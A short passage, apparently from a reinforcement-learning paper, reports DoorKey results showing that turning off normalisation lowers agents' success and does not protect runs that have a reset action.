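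Turning normalisation off has drawbacks as a remedy. Agents that learned from the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none without it. Turning it off also gave no protection against the reset action, since all 40 unnormalised runs with that action failed.
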